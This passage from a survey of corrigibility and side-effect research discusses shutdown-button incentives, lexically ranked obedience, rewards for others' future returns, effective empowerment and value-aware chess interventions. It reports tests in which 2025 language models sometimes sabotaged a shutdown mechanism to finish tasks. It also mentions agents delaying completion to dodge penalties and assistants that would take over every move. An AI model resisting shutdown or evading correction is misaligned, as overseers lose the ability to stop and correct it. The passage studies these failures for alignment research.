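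Their second proposal concerns direct orders to shut down. It starts from Thornley's result that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to make them press it. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will often prefer one or the other. Benavoli and colleagues get the same result when the robot adds a score for its task to a score for shutdown. For example, a robot that earns 20 for being off and 10 for a delivery has reason to get itself switched off when nobody has asked.

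They make the value of shutting down depend on the instruction, so that the robot should be off if the human says so and on if not. They also give obedience lexical priority, which means that the robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in the title refers to this priority, since no finite amount of task reward can make up for evading an order. If obedience instead earned a bonus of 20, the robot would disobey to make a delivery it valued at 40. Nayebi (2025) also puts deference to the human first, with a penalty like AUP's ranked below it.

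A strict ranking is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If the robot put avoiding even a tiny chance of missing an order ahead of its task, it might never leave the human's side, because every delivery slightly raises that chance. The system also has to acquire the ranking, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from preference data. They cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which 2025 language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

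### Counting what other people can still do

Limits on an agent's own ability do not restrict other systems that it sets up. They can also miss harm that leaves the agent's abilities intact. For example, an agent that takes the only key to a workshop can still use the workshop while keeping everyone else out.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward an agent for what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. At every step, the agent receives its own reward multiplied by a weight α₁. When it reaches a final state s′, it also receives

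γ × α₂ × Σ over value functions V of P(V) × V(s′).

Each V is the return that another person or group could expect from that state. This resembles the future-task bonus of Krakovna and colleagues, except that the value functions belong to people with their own abilities. In a variant, the agent gets no credit for raising a value above its starting level, so it has a reason to avoid harming people but not to do them favours.

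The idea was tested in a simulated kitchen that agents use one after another. The table compares the idea with no bonus and with a bonus modelled on that of Krakovna and colleagues. Each cell gives the first agent's extra steps, then the next agent's.

| Task | No bonus | Own future tasks | Others' future returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
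| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, both bonuses lead the first agent to close the fridge, which keeps the food from spoiling. The bonuses have different effects when the agents differ. In the peanut task, the next agent has an allergy, so the first agent has to disinfect the kitchen, not just wipe it down. In the salt task, a tall agent that imagines itself coming back puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent needs an extra step to reach it. In the cookies task, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

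The weight α₂ determines how much of its own reward the agent will give up for other people's convenience. In another test, an agent had to leave a key in one of three places, and each step reduced its reward by 1. With α₂ = 1, it chose the nearest place, which only 40 per cent of the others could reach. With α₂ = 5, it chose a place that 80 per cent could reach, and with α₂ = 25, one that all of them could reach. Ignoring discounting, making the key available to the last 20 per cent is worth one step at a weight of 5 and five steps at a weight of 25. A high weight can also be wasteful. In a world based on Minecraft, the agent eventually carried so much material for its successor that their average reward fell.

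These results depend on knowing what others want. In most of the experiments, the first agent knew the next one's value function exactly, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution over value functions could lead to harm. The agent may also delay finishing to avoid being penalized for the damage. Since the others act only after it has finished, nobody can interrupt it. The tests therefore cover the state in which an agent leaves the world, but not whether it would accept correction.

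### Empowering the human without inferring a reward

Other researchers try to protect people's options without estimating what anyone wants. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to maximise the human's influence over the future. They measure influence by mutual information, which is how much knowing the human's present action improves a prediction of a later state. They call its discounted sum over time effective empowerment. It is "effective" because it measures the influence people have when they behave as they actually do, not the most they could have.

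This measure handles the storeroom case without using any returns. Suppose the human is equally likely to ask for speed or for care. If the robot stays in earshot and obeys, the human's request determines which delivery happens, so the human has one bit of influence. If the robot is in the storeroom, the request changes nothing and the influence is zero.

But the measure undervalues orders that people rarely give. If the human stops the assistant only once in a hundred times, obeying stop orders gives the human about 0.08 bits of influence, however bad the disaster they prevent. An assistant might give up that influence to let the human choose between two colours of wrapping paper, which gives a full bit if both are equally popular.

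Myers and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the average reward of a noisily rational human is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of effective empowerment. The assumptions are that people's goals are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable and that the horizon is long enough. Because the result is only a lower bound, raising empowerment doesn't always raise the reward. The assumption about goals is also doubtful, for the same reason that random auxiliary rewards can be a poor guide in large worlds.

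Neural networks estimate the measure by learning to predict future states, once with the human's action and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the assistant's reward. The main test used Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant moves ingredients and dishes for a simulated human trained to imitate people. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
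|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests with no real people, the new method beat a random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent. The comparison with reward inference is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general, because that baseline was never more than a point better than random and was far worse in one kitchen.

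In Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot. It followed the human's lead even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker. Increasing people's influence can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and an assistant shouldn't try to prevent people from having children. Someone also has to decide whose influence counts. Reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that disempowers people.

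### What people will really do with their options

Attainable utility assumes that the agent makes the best use of every option, which is a poor assumption about people. An off switch at the bottom of a long menu counts fully towards a person's attainable utility, but it is little help if the person won't find it in time.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, instead value a state by how well the person will actually do from there. With π_H for the human's policy, the benefit of replacing the human's move with action a is

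Q^π_H(s, a) − V^π_H(s),

where both values assume that the human makes every later move. If the assistant can step in only once, the best action is the one with the highest Q^π_H, even if an expert would prefer another.

A test of this in chess used a model of human play trained on 256 million positions from online games. In simulations with one move replaced, the method had a higher win rate than Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, at every skill level. The gap was over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. Stockfish assumes perfect play after the move, which is closer to the truth for stronger players.

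Twenty people then played 600 games, each starting just after a human move, a Stockfish move or a move chosen by the new method. The researchers picked positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with the new method than with Stockfish, and the gap was over 35 points in the weakest group. The strongest players showed no difference, despite the predicted advantage. The study supports the idea for ordinary players, but the selected positions make the effect much larger than it would be in typical play.

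This way of valuing states would give a rarely used off switch its proper weight. If a person stops the delivery robot one time in a hundred, and stopping it saves 100 points, the switch is worth 1 point. But the calculation requires a known reward, as in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

It also doesn't protect people from an assistant that takes over. Narayanan and colleagues limit how often the assistant may intervene, partly because frequent intervention reduces a chess player's autonomy. Stockfish's recommendations won more games when the simulated assistant could choose more than about half of the moves for players rated 800, or more than 5 per cent for those rated 2400. Without the limit, an assistant rewarded only for the game's result would do best by making every move itself.
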